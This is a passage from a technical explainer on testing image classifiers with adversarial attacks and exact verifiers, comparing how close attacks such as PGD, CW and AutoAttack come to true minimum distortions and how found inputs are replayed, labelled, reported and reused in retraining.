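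A minimum's basin of attraction is the set of starting points from which descent ends at that minimum. In the example, the basin that leads to a counterexample covers 25% of the region at a radius of 1 and 37% at a radius just under 2. At a radius of 2, descent succeeds from every starting point because both directions end at a tie. An attack is therefore most likely to fail when the nearest counterexample lies just inside the radius.

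A one-dimensional example overstates how well restarts work. If ten inputs each had to start in the right 29% of their range, a random start would succeed about 4 times in a million, and ten restarts would hardly help. Real networks may not be this difficult. The losses from Mądry and colleagues' restarts cluster tightly, which suggests that most starts lead to about equally good results. But there could still be a better minimum whose basin was too small for any of the starts to hit.

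PGD also overshoots. Starting at −0.8, it passes the tie at −1 and continues to −1.2, where m is lowest. The tester can correct this by bisecting the line between the result and the seed, which locates the tie to within 0.001 in eleven runs of the network.

### How far from the minimum attacks stop

In 2017, Carlini and colleagues compared the distances found by the CW attack with exact distances from the logic-based solver Reluplex. For each of ten MNIST images and each of the nine wrong digits, CW supplied a counterexample and Reluplex searched for a closer one. They tested two versions of a network with three layers of 24 ReLUs, one with ordinary training and one trained on PGD examples. The table covers only the searches that Reluplex finished.

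| Network and distance | Finished | Average CW distance | Average minimum | Average improvement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary, L-infinity | 38 of 90 | 0.042 | 0.038 | 11.6% |
| PGD-trained, L-infinity | 81 of 90 | 0.211 | 0.193 | 11.6% |
| PGD-trained, L1 | 64 of 90 | 6.44 | 6.36 | 6.3% |

Only six searches finished with L1 distance on the ordinary network, too few to draw a conclusion. Including the unfinished searches lowers the average improvement in the first row to 6.0%. This probably understates the possible improvement over CW, because those searches ran out of time before Reluplex had ruled out closer counterexamples.

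In many individual cases, the minimum distance was 30% or 40% below the distance CW found. Carlini and colleagues attributed the worst cases to gradient descent first moving away from the nearest counterexample, as it does in the example network. When they moved the seed a small step towards that counterexample, descent converged to it. Taking random steps before descent did not help much, which fits the warning about restarts in many dimensions.

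The large gaps also tended to occur on the same seed images. For one image of a 9, the minimum distance was 21% to 47% below the attack's, depending on the target digit. If an exact search finds a large gap for one target, the tester should also distrust the attack's distances for that seed's other targets.

Marro and Lombardi (2023), in *Computational Asymmetries in Robust Classification*, ran a much larger comparison. They took about 2,300 test images each from MNIST and CIFAR-10 and trained nine networks per dataset, with 2,000 to 80,000 parameters. They ran seven attacks on every image and kept the closest counterexample any attack found. They then used MIPVerify, Tjeng and colleagues' mixed-integer tool, to search for the exact L-infinity distance to the nearest counterexample.

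The pool of attacks overestimated the distance by 4.09% on average for MNIST and 2.21% for CIFAR-10. For CIFAR-10, 98% of the errors were smaller than one pixel level (1/255). For MNIST, 80% were. Single attacks did much worse:

| Attack | Overestimate, MNIST | Overestimate, CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|
| FGSM | 44% | 32% |
| DeepFool, which repeatedly treats the network as linear | 22% | 6% |
| CW | 18% | 11% |
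| PGD | 11% | 19% |
| Brendel and Bethge, which moves along the boundary | 19% | 509% |
| All seven together | 4% | 2% |

No single attack was best on both datasets. The Brendel and Bethge attack was the worst in the table on CIFAR-10, yet removing it from the pool raised the MNIST overestimate from 4.1% to 6.8%. It evidently does well on images where the other attacks do badly. Using a variety of attacks helped more than extra computing time. A faster version of the pool, which ran most attacks for far fewer steps, overestimated by 4.65% on MNIST and 2.04% on CIFAR-10.

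The errors were also consistent. A straight line fitted to the attack distances explained, on average, 99.2% of the variation in the exact distances for MNIST and 99.7% for CIFAR-10. The tester can subtract a consistent overestimate, so it does little harm.

Marro and Lombardi tested a cautious version of this correction, fitted so that the corrected distance should exceed the true one for only 1% of images. On images not used in the fit, the corrected distance was too large for 0.9% to 1.3% of images in 35 of 36 settings, and for 4.1% in the other. A tester could therefore solve a few hundred seeds exactly, fit a correction, and use attacks for the rest. However, the corrected distances are estimates, and the correction applies only to the network it was fitted on.

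Errors may well be larger on other networks or with less carefully tuned attacks. Marro and Lombardi spent about four months looking for reasonably accurate networks that MIPVerify could still solve. Five of their six layouts have a single hidden layer, and the best CIFAR-10 network labels only 56% of images correctly. They also spent about three months tuning the attacks by hand. On one PGD-trained MNIST network, the pool's average overestimate was already 8.8%, and fewer than half the errors were below 1/255.

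They also left out the images for which MIPVerify did not prove an optimum. These made up 12% of the MNIST cases and 16% of the CIFAR-10 cases on average, but 44% for one network. MIPVerify used the attack's distance to limit the search, so a poor attack result gave it a larger region to search. The excluded images may therefore include some of the attacks' worst failures.

The public dataset UG100 contains all the counterexamples from the attacks and from MIPVerify. Anyone with a new attack can run it on the same networks and compare its distances with the exact ones without rerunning the solver.

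### Which counterexamples attacks miss

If the radius is fixed, the attack either finds a counterexample within it or fails. Tjeng and colleagues compared PGD with exact results on four MNIST networks with the same layout. Error here means the share of test images that the network mislabels or can be made to mislabel by changes within the radius.

| Radius | Error found by PGD | Exact error | Vulnerable images PGD missed |
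|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 4.11% | 4.38% | 11% |
| 0.2 | 9.54% | 10.68% | 18% |
| 0.3 | 22.70% | 25.79% | 21% |
| 0.4 | 39.22% | 48.98% | 43% |

The last column leaves out images that the network mislabels without any change, because these need no attack. Counting them would make PGD look better than it is. At a radius of 0.4, the network mislabels 26% of the unaltered images.

Each network was trained to resist changes within its own radius, so the trend does not come from the radius alone. PGD nearly always succeeded when the minimum distortion was small and failed much more often when it was close to the radius, as expected from the basins in the example. At the same minimum distortion, PGD also did worse on networks trained for a larger radius. Tjeng and colleagues point out that a network could be trained to place its counterexamples just inside the radius, and would then appear robust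 when tested with PGD even though it was not.

The analysis by distance used a single random start per image, and a stronger attack would probably have missed less. The usual choice today is AutoAttack, which combines four attacks. *Neither Adversarial Training Nor Purification* (2026) describes two of them as versions of PGD without settings to tune. The others are FAB, which looks for the nearest boundary point, and Square, which tries random square-shaped changes and needs no gradients.

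The choice of attack can considerably change a network's measured robustness. *Catastrophic Overfitting, Entropy Gap and Participation Ratio* (2025) reports that a large CIFAR-10 network labelled 51.31% of images correctly under 50 steps of PGD, but only 42.43% under AutoAttack. Testing with PGD alone would have overstated the network's robustness by nearly nine percentage points.

The difference is smaller when the single attacks are strong. In *How Much Do ℓ1 Attacks Need Concentrated Perturbations?* (2026), AutoAttack's L1 version changed the label of 98.5% of 1,000 CIFAR-10 images, while two single attacks changed 96.2% and 95.7%. *Stop Walking in Circles! Bailing Out Early in Projected Gradient Descent* (2025) found that random restarts bring only marginal gains and that plain PGD with a fixed step size often beats AutoAttack's self-adjusting version. It also saves time by stopping PGD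 when it starts to cycle through the same points. Most of its results on ImageNet, a collection of larger photographs, were within 1% of published AutoAttack scores.

These comparisons only test attacks against each other, so they cannot show what AutoAttack misses. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2022) provide some evidence on that in *A Branch and Bound Framework for Stronger Adversarial Attacks of ReLU Networks*. They ran AutoAttack and two kinds of PGD, each with 500 restarts of 1,000 steps, on all 10,000 test images for each of eight networks. They then used α,β-CROWN to try to prove the remaining images safe.

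On six of the networks, the attacks found counterexamples for 13,430 images. Another 3,200 images had neither a counterexample nor a proof of safety. A new attack that uses branch and bound then found counterexamples for 88 of these. The first attacks had therefore found between 81% and 99.3% of the vulnerable images, depending on how many of the remaining 3,112 are safe.

The range is much narrower for one MNIST network, on which the attacks found 97.1% to 98.7% of the vulnerable images at a radius of 0.3. In the test by Tjeng and colleagues, PGD found 79% at the same radius. The two networks were trained differently, so the figures are not directly comparable, but weak attack settings probably explain much of the difference.

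### Combining the two

The new attack, BaB-Attack, searches over which ReLUs are on or off instead of over pixel values. It first runs attacks that take little compute and collects their near misses, which are inputs where an incorrect class scores almost as high as the correct one. Two searches then run in parallel and share these near misses.

The first search starts with the whole problem. It fixes several ReLUs at a time and uses α,β-CROWN's fast bounds to discard every combination that cannot contain a counterexample. It keeps a limited number of the others, favouring those with the lowest bounds, and repeats the process. A mixed-integer solver then searches the most promising combinations. To make the solver's problem smaller, the program also fixes any ReLU that has the same setting in nearly all the near misses.

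The second search starts from a single near miss. It fixes the ReLUs on which the near misses agree and leaves the others for the solver to set. If 300 ReLUs are unstable and the near misses disagree on 30, the solver has at most 2³⁰ combinations to search instead of 2³⁰⁰, and its bounds rule out most of them. Restarting PGD from the same near misses did not help, because earlier attacks had already improved them as much as the gradient allowed.

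The table compares BaB-Attack with an ordinary mixed-integer solver on the images that had been neither successfully attacked nor proved robust. Each method had up to an hour per image, and the times are averages over runs that did not time out.

| Network | Images left | Solved by plain solver | Solved by BaB-Attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST A | 47 | 20 (66 s) | 20 (36 s) |
| MNIST B | 616 | 20 (2,210 s) | 32 (167 s) |
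| CIFAR-10 F | 1,207 | 9 (938 s) | 26 (66 s) |
| All six networks | 3,200 | 56 | 88 |

Zhang and colleagues also tried six other attacks, some with many more steps than usual. The best, Square, found counterexamples for only seven of the 3,200 images. On MNIST B, leaving out the search from near misses reduced BaB-Attack's successes from 32 to 10, so most of its successes there came from giving the solver a small neighbourhood around a good starting point.

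BaB-Attack discards parts of the search space to save time, so its failure to find a counterexample doesn't prove that none exists. It takes a few minutes per image, so it is worth running only after faster attacks have failed. According to Zhang's conference slides, it has since become part of α,β-CROWN.

Croce and Hein (2018) had already used a network's linear pieces in an attack, in *A randomized gradient-free attack on ReLU networks*. In the example network, the nearest boundary point within one piece is simple to calculate, and is x = 2 on the right of the peak and x = −1 on the left. This kind of attack optimises over linear pieces but cannot search all of them in a large network. Croce and Hein's attack beat CW in 17 of 18 experiments, by up to 9%.

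An ordinary verifier can also find counterexamples while searching for a proof. *Expressive Losses for Verified Robustness via Convex Combinations* (2023) describes a typical arrangement in which a 40-step PGD attack runs first, and branch and bound follows if the attack fails. During branch and bound, the verifier takes the input at which its lower bound on the score difference is smallest and runs the real network on it. It also repeats a gradient-based attack with randomly chosen settings.

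The example network shows why this works. Within 1.2 of the seed, the relaxation gives the lower bound m ≥ −0.05 + 0.375x, which is lowest at x = −1.2. Running the network there gives m = −0.5, so x = −1.2 is a real counterexample. The verifier finds it without branching, while PGD from the seed ends on the wrong side of the region.

### When a solver is worth the time

A solver is necessary when someone needs proof, for example because a specification allows no wrong answer within a given sensor error. It is also useful for comparing networks that are similarly robust. Suppose attacks give average distances of 0.050 for one network and 0.053 for another, so the second looks more robust. In Marro and Lombardi's MNIST tests, attacks overestimated the distance by an average of 1.5% to 8.8%, depending on the network. If the overestimate were 1.5% for the first network and 8.8% for the second,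 the true average distances would be about 0.0493 and 0.0487, and the first would be more robust.

Hard constraints are another reason to use a solver. PGD handles pixel ranges and L-infinity limits easily because it can clip each value separately. If the inputs must also satisfy several linear constraints, PGD may have to solve a small optimisation problem at every step to bring the input back into the allowed set.

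Whole-number inputs are even harder for a gradient-based attack. Suppose a network that values houses takes the number of rooms as an input, and the attack ends at 3.4 rooms. Rounding down to 3 may restore the original answer, and rounding up to 4 may exceed the allowed distance. A similar problem arises when the attack ends between two categories. If there are few combinations of whole numbers and categories, the tester can run a separate attack on the remaining inputs for each one. If there are many, a solver is the natural choice.

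Gradients can also be misleading. Suppose a developer multiplies every class score by 1,000. The labels and the decision boundary stay the same, but a score difference of 1 becomes 1,000. The computer then rounds the current class's softmax probability to 1, so the gradient of the usual loss becomes zero and PGD does not move. An attack on the scores themselves avoids this problem, but networks with step units still require a solver or an attack that uses no gradients.

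However, a solver does not always find more counterexamples than a gradient-based attack. On the network in the first row of the radius table, Tjeng and colleagues found fewer with the free solver GLPK than with PGD, because GLPK ran out of time on almost 4% of the images.

### When an attack is enough

The main advantage of attacks is that they need less computation. Marro and Lombardi's full comparison, which included test runs and the slower attacks as well as MIPVerify, took about 45,000 core-hours on a computing cluster, or roughly one core-hour for each pair of image and network. The faster attack pool took about eight hours on one desktop computer with an ordinary graphics card, or 0.7 seconds per pair. The hardware and tasks differ, so these figures do not give an exact ratio, but the gap is large enough to determine which method most testers can run.

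An attack is also the practical choice for large networks and for layers that do not fit the mixed-integer encoding. It needs only the network's output and gradient, which standard software computes as readily for sigmoids, tanh and attention layers as for ReLUs. The time per step grows about as fast as the time to run the network. L2 distance causes no special difficulty.

Some uses need an answer immediately. Marro and Lombardi propose a check called Counter-Attack, which runs an attack on every input a classifier receives. If the attack finds a counterexample within a chosen distance, the system passes the input to a person or to a slower, more reliable model. Using an exact solver for this check would guarantee that no change within that distance could alter the label unnoticed. An ordinary attack does not provide this guarantee but is fast enough for far more applications.

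Testers who only want inputs that the network gets wrong do not need a solver if an attack succeeds. They can confirm the result by running the network, and a solver could only find an error closer to the seed. A failed attack is less conclusive. If a varied pool of attacks with well-chosen settings finds nothing, that is reasonable evidence that the network is robust around the seed, but one failed PGD run from one start is poor evidence, especially at a large radius.

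### A decision table

An attack should come first in almost every case, and the table gives the next step for each situation. The limits on network size are rough and refer to unstable ReLUs in the region searched. The tester can count these by computing the bounds for a few seeds.

| Network | Inputs | Proof needed? | Time per seed | Method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Up to a few hundred unstable ReLUs | Pixels or sensor readings | Yes | Minutes | Attack pool, then a mixed-integer solver |
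| Up to a few hundred unstable ReLUs | Whole numbers, many categories or linear laws | Yes or no | Minutes | Mixed-integer solver, with an attack only if it can respect the constraints |
| Up to a few hundred unstable ReLUs | Pixels or sensor readings | No | Seconds | Attack pool, with exact distances for a sample of seeds to correct the rest |
| Many hundreds of unstable ReLUs | Pixels or sensor readings | Yes | Minutes to an hour | Attack pool, then a GPU verifier, accepting an interval for some seeds |
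| Many hundreds of unstable ReLUs | Pixels or sensor readings | No, but a missed counterexample would be costly | Minutes to an hour | Attack pool, then a branch-and-bound attack on the seeds that resist |
| Step units or rounded values | Any | Yes | Minutes to an hour | Mixed-integer solver, on small networks only |
| Step units or rounded values | Any | No | Seconds to minutes | An attack without gradients, or a layer-by-layer search such as IProp |
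| Too large for a verifier, or with layers it does not support | Pixels or other continuous values | No, since none is available | Seconds to minutes | AutoAttack or a similar pool, reporting the distance as an upper limit |

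## Using the found inputs as tests

A test consists of an input and an expected answer. The solver supplies only the input, which it finds using a mathematical model of the network. The tester still has to confirm that the deployed network gives the same result as the model and decide what the right answer is.

### Replaying the input

The tester should run each found input through the network on the software and hardware used in deployment, and ignore the scores the solver reports. The organisers of the verification competition, Ladner and colleagues, also discard all submitted outputs and compute their own from the inputs, because some programs submitted counterexamples with missing or incorrect outputs.

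In 2026 the organisers also stopped accepting inputs that lie slightly outside the permitted region. Under the old rule, two contradictory answers could both count as correct. For example, if the region had a radius of 0.1, one program could return a counterexample at 0.1000001 while another correctly proved that there was none within 0.1. If an input lies within the region but its recomputed scores miss the required condition by no more than 0.0001, the program still gets its points, but the organisers do not use that counterexample to overrule another program's proof. A tester should keep such borderline inputs out of the test suite, because their label may differ from one machine to another.

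A search for the nearest input with a different answer always ends at a tie or very close to one, as at x = −1 on the one-input example network. The score difference near that point is m = 2.5 + 2.5x, so requiring m to be at most −0.1 moves the search result to x = −1.04. The tester can then report 1 as the minimum distortion and store −1.04 as the test. A margin of 0.1 makes the rival's softmax probability about 1.1 times that of the current class. On a network with much larger scores, the same margin could be lost to rounding error.

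Proofs need a positive margin, because even if no input within the radius has m ≤ −0.1, there may still be one with m = −0.05. The simplest approach is to minimise m within the radius. A solution with m ≤ −0.1 gives a test, and a proved lower bound above a small positive number, such as 0.001, counts as a proof. Results in between are unresolved.

The next step is to round the input to the format the system uses. If the example network's input has one decimal place, −1.04 becomes −1.0, which is back at the tie. Rounding away from the seed instead gives −1.1, where m = −0.25.

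In an image file with 256 levels per pixel, rounding moves each pixel value by up to 1/510 of its range. If the score difference has a slope of about 0.05 for each pixel of a 784-pixel image, rounding could shift it by up to 0.077, so a margin of 0.1 is enough. The typical shift is only about 0.002, because most rounding errors cancel out.

Rounding can also push an image out of the permitted region. A limit of 0.1 is 25.5 levels, so a pixel changed by the full limit has to be rounded to a change of 25 or 26 levels, and 26 exceeds the limit. Rounding these pixels towards the seed keeps the image within the limit. The tester should then save the file, load it through the system's normal input path and check the label again, since resizing or compression can undo a small change.

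### When numerical error makes a verifier wrong

Computers store numbers to a limited precision, about 16 digits in the common double-precision format, so the order of additions can change a result. In *Fooling a Complete Neural Network Verifier*, Zombori, Bánhelyi and colleagues (2021) note that 10²⁰ + 2020 − 10²⁰ comes out as 0, while 10²⁰ − 10²⁰ + 2020 comes out as 2020. They built a network with extremely large weights in which a similar error made MIPVerify miss every counterexample, whichever of three solvers it used. Such weights are very unusual in trained networks, but the paper also shows how to disguise them. This matters most to anyone certifying a network from a supplier they do not trust.

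Ordinary trained networks can have the problem too, on a smaller scale. Jia and Rinard (2020), in *Exploiting Verified Neural Networks via Floating Point Numerical Error*, started from 32 MNIST images and 32 CIFAR-10 images. They dimmed each image until MIPVerify could only just prove it safe, then searched the supposedly safe region for an image that the real network mislabelled. They tried this with five methods available in PyTorch for computing the network's convolutions, and succeeded in 82 of 320 cases. The search succeeded in 32 of 64 attempts with a fast GPU method that has larger rounding errors, and in 8 to 18 of 64 with each of the other four.

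The rate for ordinary proofs should be much lower, because Jia and Rinard deliberately chose images at the edge of what the verifier could prove. But a bisection for the minimum distortion also ends at that edge. Once it has narrowed the distance to an interval of 0.001, its last proof covers a region that almost touches a counterexample. Rounding the proved radius down and requiring a positive score margin both reduce the risk. The largest score difference that Jia and Rinard overcame was 0.00032. But they warn that neither precaution is a guarantee, partly because an adversary can rescale a network's scores.

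A guarantee requires the verifier's bounds to allow for the rounding errors of the particular software that runs the network. Networks with exact arithmetic, such as binarised ones, avoid this problem. *Floating-Point Neural Network Verification at the Software Level* (2025) studies a third option, verifying the code that runs the network, including its number format. It describes the results of earlier attempts as mixed.

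A bug in the verifier is harder to notice when it produces a false proof than when it produces a false counterexample, which a tester can expose by running it through the network. *Testing Neural Network Verifiers* (2024) points out that the usual benchmarks don't help when no program can find a counterexample, because nobody knows the true answer. It therefore offers problems with deliberately hidden counterexamples, so that testers can check a verifier before relying on it. Kaulen and colleagues report that the competition's organisers would eventually like verifiers to output their proofs. A separate, simpler program could then check them.

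### Settling the right answer

There are four common ways to get the expected answer for a test.

| Source of the answer | Works well for | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| The seed's label | Changes too small to alter the true class | Wrong if the true class changes on the way |
| People | Images, sound and text | Slow, and people disagree about unclear inputs |
| A simulator or reference model | Physical systems and compressed networks | May be wrong itself |
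| A rule for pairs of inputs | Cases where nobody knows the exact answer | Does not show which of the two answers is wrong |

Most test generators copy the seed's label to the found input, which takes no work. This fails if the seed was mislabelled, if the change turns the input into something else, or if the true answer changes abruptly between the seed and the found input.

Riccio and Tonella (2022), in *When and Why Test Generators for Deep Learning Produce Invalid Inputs*, measured how often this happens. They ran five generators on classifiers for MNIST, SVHN (photographs of house numbers) and ImageNet. Every seed image showed a "5" or, for ImageNet, a pizza, and every generated image changed the network's answer. They recruited 220 people, showed each image to two of them and left out images on which the two disagreed about validity.

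The first figure in each cell is the share of images that people recognised as belonging to the classifier's domain. The second is the share of those images that still showed the seed's class.

| Generator | What it changes | MNIST | SVHN | ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepXplore | Pixels: patches and brightness | 81%, 92% | 77%, 79% | 90%, 94% |
| DLFuzz | Pixels: faint noise | 100%, 99% | 96%, 50% | 100%, 95% |
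| Sinvad | Input of a generative model | 100%, 58% | 90%, 9% | 60%, 83% |
| Feature Perturbations | Inner layers of a generative model | 99%, 54% | 81%, 46% | 100%, 100% |
| DeepJanus | Curves in a drawing of the digit | 100%, 93% | 61%, 9% | not run |

On SVHN, only 38% of the valid images kept their label on average, and the rest only appeared to be errors. If a "5" has turned into a "1" and the network classifies it as "1", the classification is correct and the test's expected label is wrong.

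A solver's images should be most like DLFuzz's, because both methods make small changes to the pixels of a real image. The 50% for DLFuzz on SVHN is therefore a reason for caution, although small, blurred house numbers can be hard to read even unaltered. A tester can separate the two effects by including some unaltered seeds among the images that people label.

Software filters cannot yet replace people in judging whether these images are valid. Riccio and Tonella tried two filters that reject an image if a network trained on the original data reconstructs it badly. Overall, the filters agreed with people 78% of the time. But on DeepXplore's MNIST images, both accepted all 18 that people had rejected, and of the 75 that people considered valid, one filter rejected 60 and the other 65. Even a perfect filter of this kind would check only whether an image is valid, not which class it shows.

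People should label the images without seeing the seed or the network's answer, and they need a "none of these" option. Riccio and Tonella also included one obvious image in every survey to exclude people who were not paying attention. A search over a few hundred seeds may produce only a few dozen counterexamples, so three people can usually label each one. If they can't agree, the image doesn't have a clear right answer and shouldn't be a pass-or-fail test.

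For a controller, a simulator can often compute the right answer. A reference model, such as a larger network for the same task, is less reliable because it may make the same mistakes. If the two networks disagree, the tester knows only that at least one is wrong. The comparison is more useful when the deployed network is a compressed copy of the reference, because the copy is supposed to match the original and any disagreement is a defect in the compression.

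A rule relating the network's outputs for two inputs can reveal an error even when nobody knows the right answer for either. For example, adding a room to a house without changing anything else should not reduce its estimated value. The solver can search directly for a violation using two copies of the network whose inputs differ by one room. VNN-LIB, the standard language for stating such problems, originally could not express properties that involve applying a network more than once. According to Ladner and colleagues, version 2.0, released in 2026, removes this limitation.

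### Reporting the results

Suppose a tester picks 200 correctly classified seeds at random and searches within a fixed radius of each. The solver finds counterexamples for 24 seeds, proves that 160 have none, and runs out of time on the other 16. The share of seeds with a counterexample is therefore between 12% (24/200) and 20% (40/200).

Leaving out the unresolved seeds and reporting 24/184, or 13%, would be wrong because it assumes that those seeds are as likely to have a counterexample as the others. They were the hardest for the solver and may well be different. Reporting 88% of the seeds as robust would be worse, because it counts every time-out as a proof of robustness.

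The range of 12% to 20% covers only these 200 seeds. The rate among all the inputs they came from could be about 8% to 26%, using 95% confidence intervals to account for chance in which seeds the tester picked. More solver time narrows the 12% to 20% range, but reducing the sampling uncertainty requires more seeds.

Labelling can widen the range again. Suppose people decide that 4 of the 24 counterexamples are ambiguous or show another digit. The region around each of these 4 seeds may still contain a different, genuine counterexample, so the seeds count as unresolved and the range becomes 10% to 20%. If this happens often, the radius is too large for the requirement to make sense.

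If the 200 seeds were chosen because they were the closest to the boundary among 10,000 test images, the range of 12% to 20% would be a poor guide to the network as a whole. The original counts would show only that at least 24 of the 10,000 images, or 0.24%, have a counterexample within the radius.

The share of seeds with counterexamples at a single radius also doesn't show how robust the remaining seeds are. Two networks may both have counterexamples for 12% of seeds within 0.1, yest most of the remaining seeds may be safe only up to 0.11 in one network and up to 0.3 in the other. In *Robustness Distributions in Neural Network Verification*, Bosman, Berger and colleagues therefore recommend reporting how the minimum distortion is distributed across seeds. They estimated this distribution for 12 conventionally trained MNIST networks, using the correctly classified images among the first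 100 training and first 100 test images. They tried L-infinity radii from 0.001 to 0.399 in steps of 0.002. Time-outs or other failures left the minimum distortion uncertain by more than one step for only 61 of the 2,301 image-network pairs.

For 11 of the 12 networks, the distances were consistent with a log-normal distribution, meaning their logarithms follow a bell curve. Such distributions have many small values and a long tail of large ones, so an average can be misleading. For example, with a median of 0.05 and a standard deviation of 0.5 in the natural logarithm, the average would be 0.057, but one seed in twenty would have a counterexample within 0.022. A report should therefore give a low percentile as well as the median. Most of the adversarially trained networks did not fit a log-normal distribution, so a tester should not assume one when estimating how many very fragile inputs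 exist.

Bosman and colleagues found no significant difference between the distributions for training and test images. On networks like these, seeds from the training set would probably not make the result look much better than it is.

If the minimum distortion of some seeds is known only to within an interval, the tester can plot two curves, one from the proved lower bounds and one from the distances of the counterexamples. The true distribution lies between them.

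These searches are slow, but some of the work can run in parallel. Bosman and colleagues tested several radii for the same seed at once and cancelled any test that another result had made unnecessary. For example, if a radius of 0.03 is safe, 0.02 must be safe too. Testing two radii at once reduced the average search from 163 minutes to 112 but used 25% more processor time. Testing eight at once reduced it to 74 minutes but used 2.7 times as much processor time as testing one.

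### Search-based boundary testing

Search-based tools look for boundary inputs by trial and error and need only the network's outputs. DeepJanus represents a digit as curves and moves their control points until it has two similar digits that the network classifies differently. Sinvad adds random changes to the input of a generative model. Mimicry, by Weissl and colleagues, blends an image with examples of the class that the network ranks second.

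Weissl and colleagues compared the three on a large image network, WideResNet-50-2, with up to 15,000 network predictions per test input. In the table, "lost the seed's class" is the share of results for which the seed's class was no longer among the network's top two. If these inputs are near a boundary at all, it is the wrong one. The last two columns are based on answers from about 20 people per dataset, who could select more than one class for an image.

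| Dataset | Tool | Lost the seed's class | Seconds per 15,000 iterations | Recognisable | Still shows the seed's class |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | Mimicry | 0% | 79 | 97% | 46% |
| MNIST | Sinvad | 1% | 3 | 79% | 36% |
| MNIST | DeepJanus | 2% | 4 | 83% | 69% |
| SVHN | Mimicry | 1% | 78 | 87% | 24% |
| SVHN | Sinvad | 23% | 4 | 67% | 13% |
| SVHN | DeepJanus | 28% | 105 | 79% | 33% |
| ImageNet | Mimicry | 7% | 413 | 71% | 19% |
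| ImageNet | Sinvad | 59% | 8 | 71% | 24% |

Mimicry stayed near the intended boundary much more reliably than the others, but it was the slowest on MNIST and ImageNet. People shown its MNIST images saw the seed's class in 46% of cases and the target class in 42%. Many of these images had therefore changed from one digit into another, so a tester cannot simply copy the seed's label.

The human results depend heavily on how the study is designed. On MNIST, 93% of DeepJanus's valid images kept their label in Riccio and Tonella's study, compared with 69% in Weissl and colleagues' study. Riccio and Tonella used only fives and required two people to agree, while Weissl and colleagues used all ten digits and a different measure.

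Weissl and colleagues measure the distance to the boundary by how close the network's top two probabilities are to 50% each. An input can score perfectly on this measure and still be very different from its seed, unlike one found by a minimum-distortion search. They did not compare Mimicry with methods that change pixels, because they see pixel changes as a test of whether the network withstands small disturbances, and Mimicry as a way to create new inputs that test whether it generalises.

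A solver is better for checking a stated tolerance on a small network, while a search-based tool is better for finding unfamiliar digits or photographs that confuse a large network, provided people label the results.

### Filling coverage targets

Some testers choose inputs to exercise as much of the network as possible instead of looking for the boundary. DeepXplore and DLFuzz try to increase neuron coverage, which is the share of hidden units that at least one test switches on.

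A solver can search directly for an input that activates an uncovered unit. On the example network, the seed x = 0 activates the first hidden unit but not the second. Requiring the second unit's input to be at least 0.1 and minimising the distance from the seed gives x = −0.6. Together, the two tests achieve full neuron coverage, but the network answers both correctly, so they do not reveal the decision boundary at x = −1.

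The solver can also prove that a target is impossible. For example, no input between −3 and 3 makes the first unit's input negative, so a tester can stop looking for such an input.

Coverage of real-world conditions is often more useful. Suppose a car's camera system has to work under ten conditions, such as weather, light and type of road, with three options for each. There are 59,049 combinations, too many to test. A common compromise is to test every pair of options, such as "snow" and "night", together at least once. The 45 pairs of conditions have nine combinations each, which makes 405 pairs of options. Each test covers 45 of them, so covering them all takes at least nine tests.

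An integer programme can choose each new test to cover as many missing pairs as possible. It has one binary variable per option, and exactly one of the variables for each condition must equal 1. Each missing pair also has a binary variable p, constrained by p ≤ u and p ≤ v, where u and v are the variables for its two options. The solver maximises the sum of the p variables. Linear constraints can exclude impossible combinations, such as snow on a hot day.

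This programme does not include the network, so it is small even if the network is large. It returns a description of a scene, and someone still has to find or create a matching image. The tester can use that image as a seed for a boundary search, and so start from rare conditions that a random sample might miss.

### Failures in use

A counterexample proves that a failure is possible, but not how often failures happen. In the earlier FGSM example, moving 784 pixels by 0.1 each in the worst direction shifted a score by about 3.9. If each pixel instead moves up or down by 0.1 at random, most of the effects cancel and the typical shift is about 0.14. Such noise would almost never change the label of a seed with a score difference of 1.

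The result is more relevant if someone might deliberately choose the worst change, or if the network has only a few inputs and every combination could occur. Riccio and Tonella likewise consider pixel changes more relevant to security testing than to functional testing, because cameras rarely produce such images unless they malfunction.

A team can check whether distance from the decision boundary predicts failures in its own system. It needs a correctly labelled sample of inputs from real use and an estimate of each input's distance from the boundary. If the inputs the network misclassified tend to lie much closer to the boundary than the others, distance is a useful warning sign. Otherwise, the tests may still expose real defects, but the team shouldn't use them to forecast an error rate.

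### Stored tests after retraining

Retraining moves the boundary, so a stored test may no longer lie near it. Suppose a new version of the example network has ties at −1.3 and 0.8 instead of −1 and 2. The stored test at −1.04 now passes, so a tester who only reruns the old inputs would conclude that the network had improved, even though the minimum distortion has fallen from 1 to 0.8.

The input and its correct label are still worth keeping, because they can show whether an old error has returned. But the tester should also store the seed, the distance measure, the radius and any other constraints, so that the whole search can run again on the new network.

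Bosman and colleagues found that, across their 12 conventionally trained MNIST networks, an image that was easy to disturb in one network was generally easy to disturb in others, though the correlation was weaker for test images than for training images. The counterexamples differed between networks and often led to different wrong labels. A fragile seed is therefore more likely to remain useful than the exact counterexample found near it. Two versions of the same network may be more alike than these 12 were, so old counterexamples could stay useful for longer in practice.

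A proof applies only to the network it was made for, so the 160 proofs in the invented case do not cover the network after any change to its weights. A practical routine is to replay the stored tests and run a gradient-based attack from every stored seed after each training run, and to repeat the solver searches before a release. The tester should also replay every stored input when only the software or hardware changes, because rounding may differ.

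## Using the found inputs as training data

Training a network on a found input with its correct label usually moves the decision boundary away from that input. A developer can add the inputs to the training data once, alternate between searching and training, or adjust the finished network under the constraint that it must classify the inputs correctly. In each case, the developer should hold out some seeds. The network will probably classify its training inputs correctly, so only new searches around the held-out seeds can show whether the minimum distortion has grown elsewhere.

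### Adding the inputs once

The simplest procedure has five steps.

1. Search around a set of training seeds and keep the inputs that the network gets wrong.
2. Label them, copying the seed's label only where that is safe, and leave out any that are ambiguous.
3. Combine them with all the clean data, meaning the original, unaltered training examples.
4. Retrain from scratch, or continue from the current weights, until accuracy on a separate set of clean examples stops improving.
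5. Search around the reserved seeds and measure accuracy on clean test data.

The developer has to choose the number of found inputs and their weight in the loss together. Suppose the developer adds 50 found digits to 60,000 clean ones and trains the network on batches of 64. The found digits make up less than 0.1% of the data, and only about one batch in nineteen will contain one. Giving each found digit the weight of 133 clean digits would raise their share of the loss to 10%, but the network might then memorise the 50 images. If there is enough solver time, searching around more seeds is better than raising the weight.

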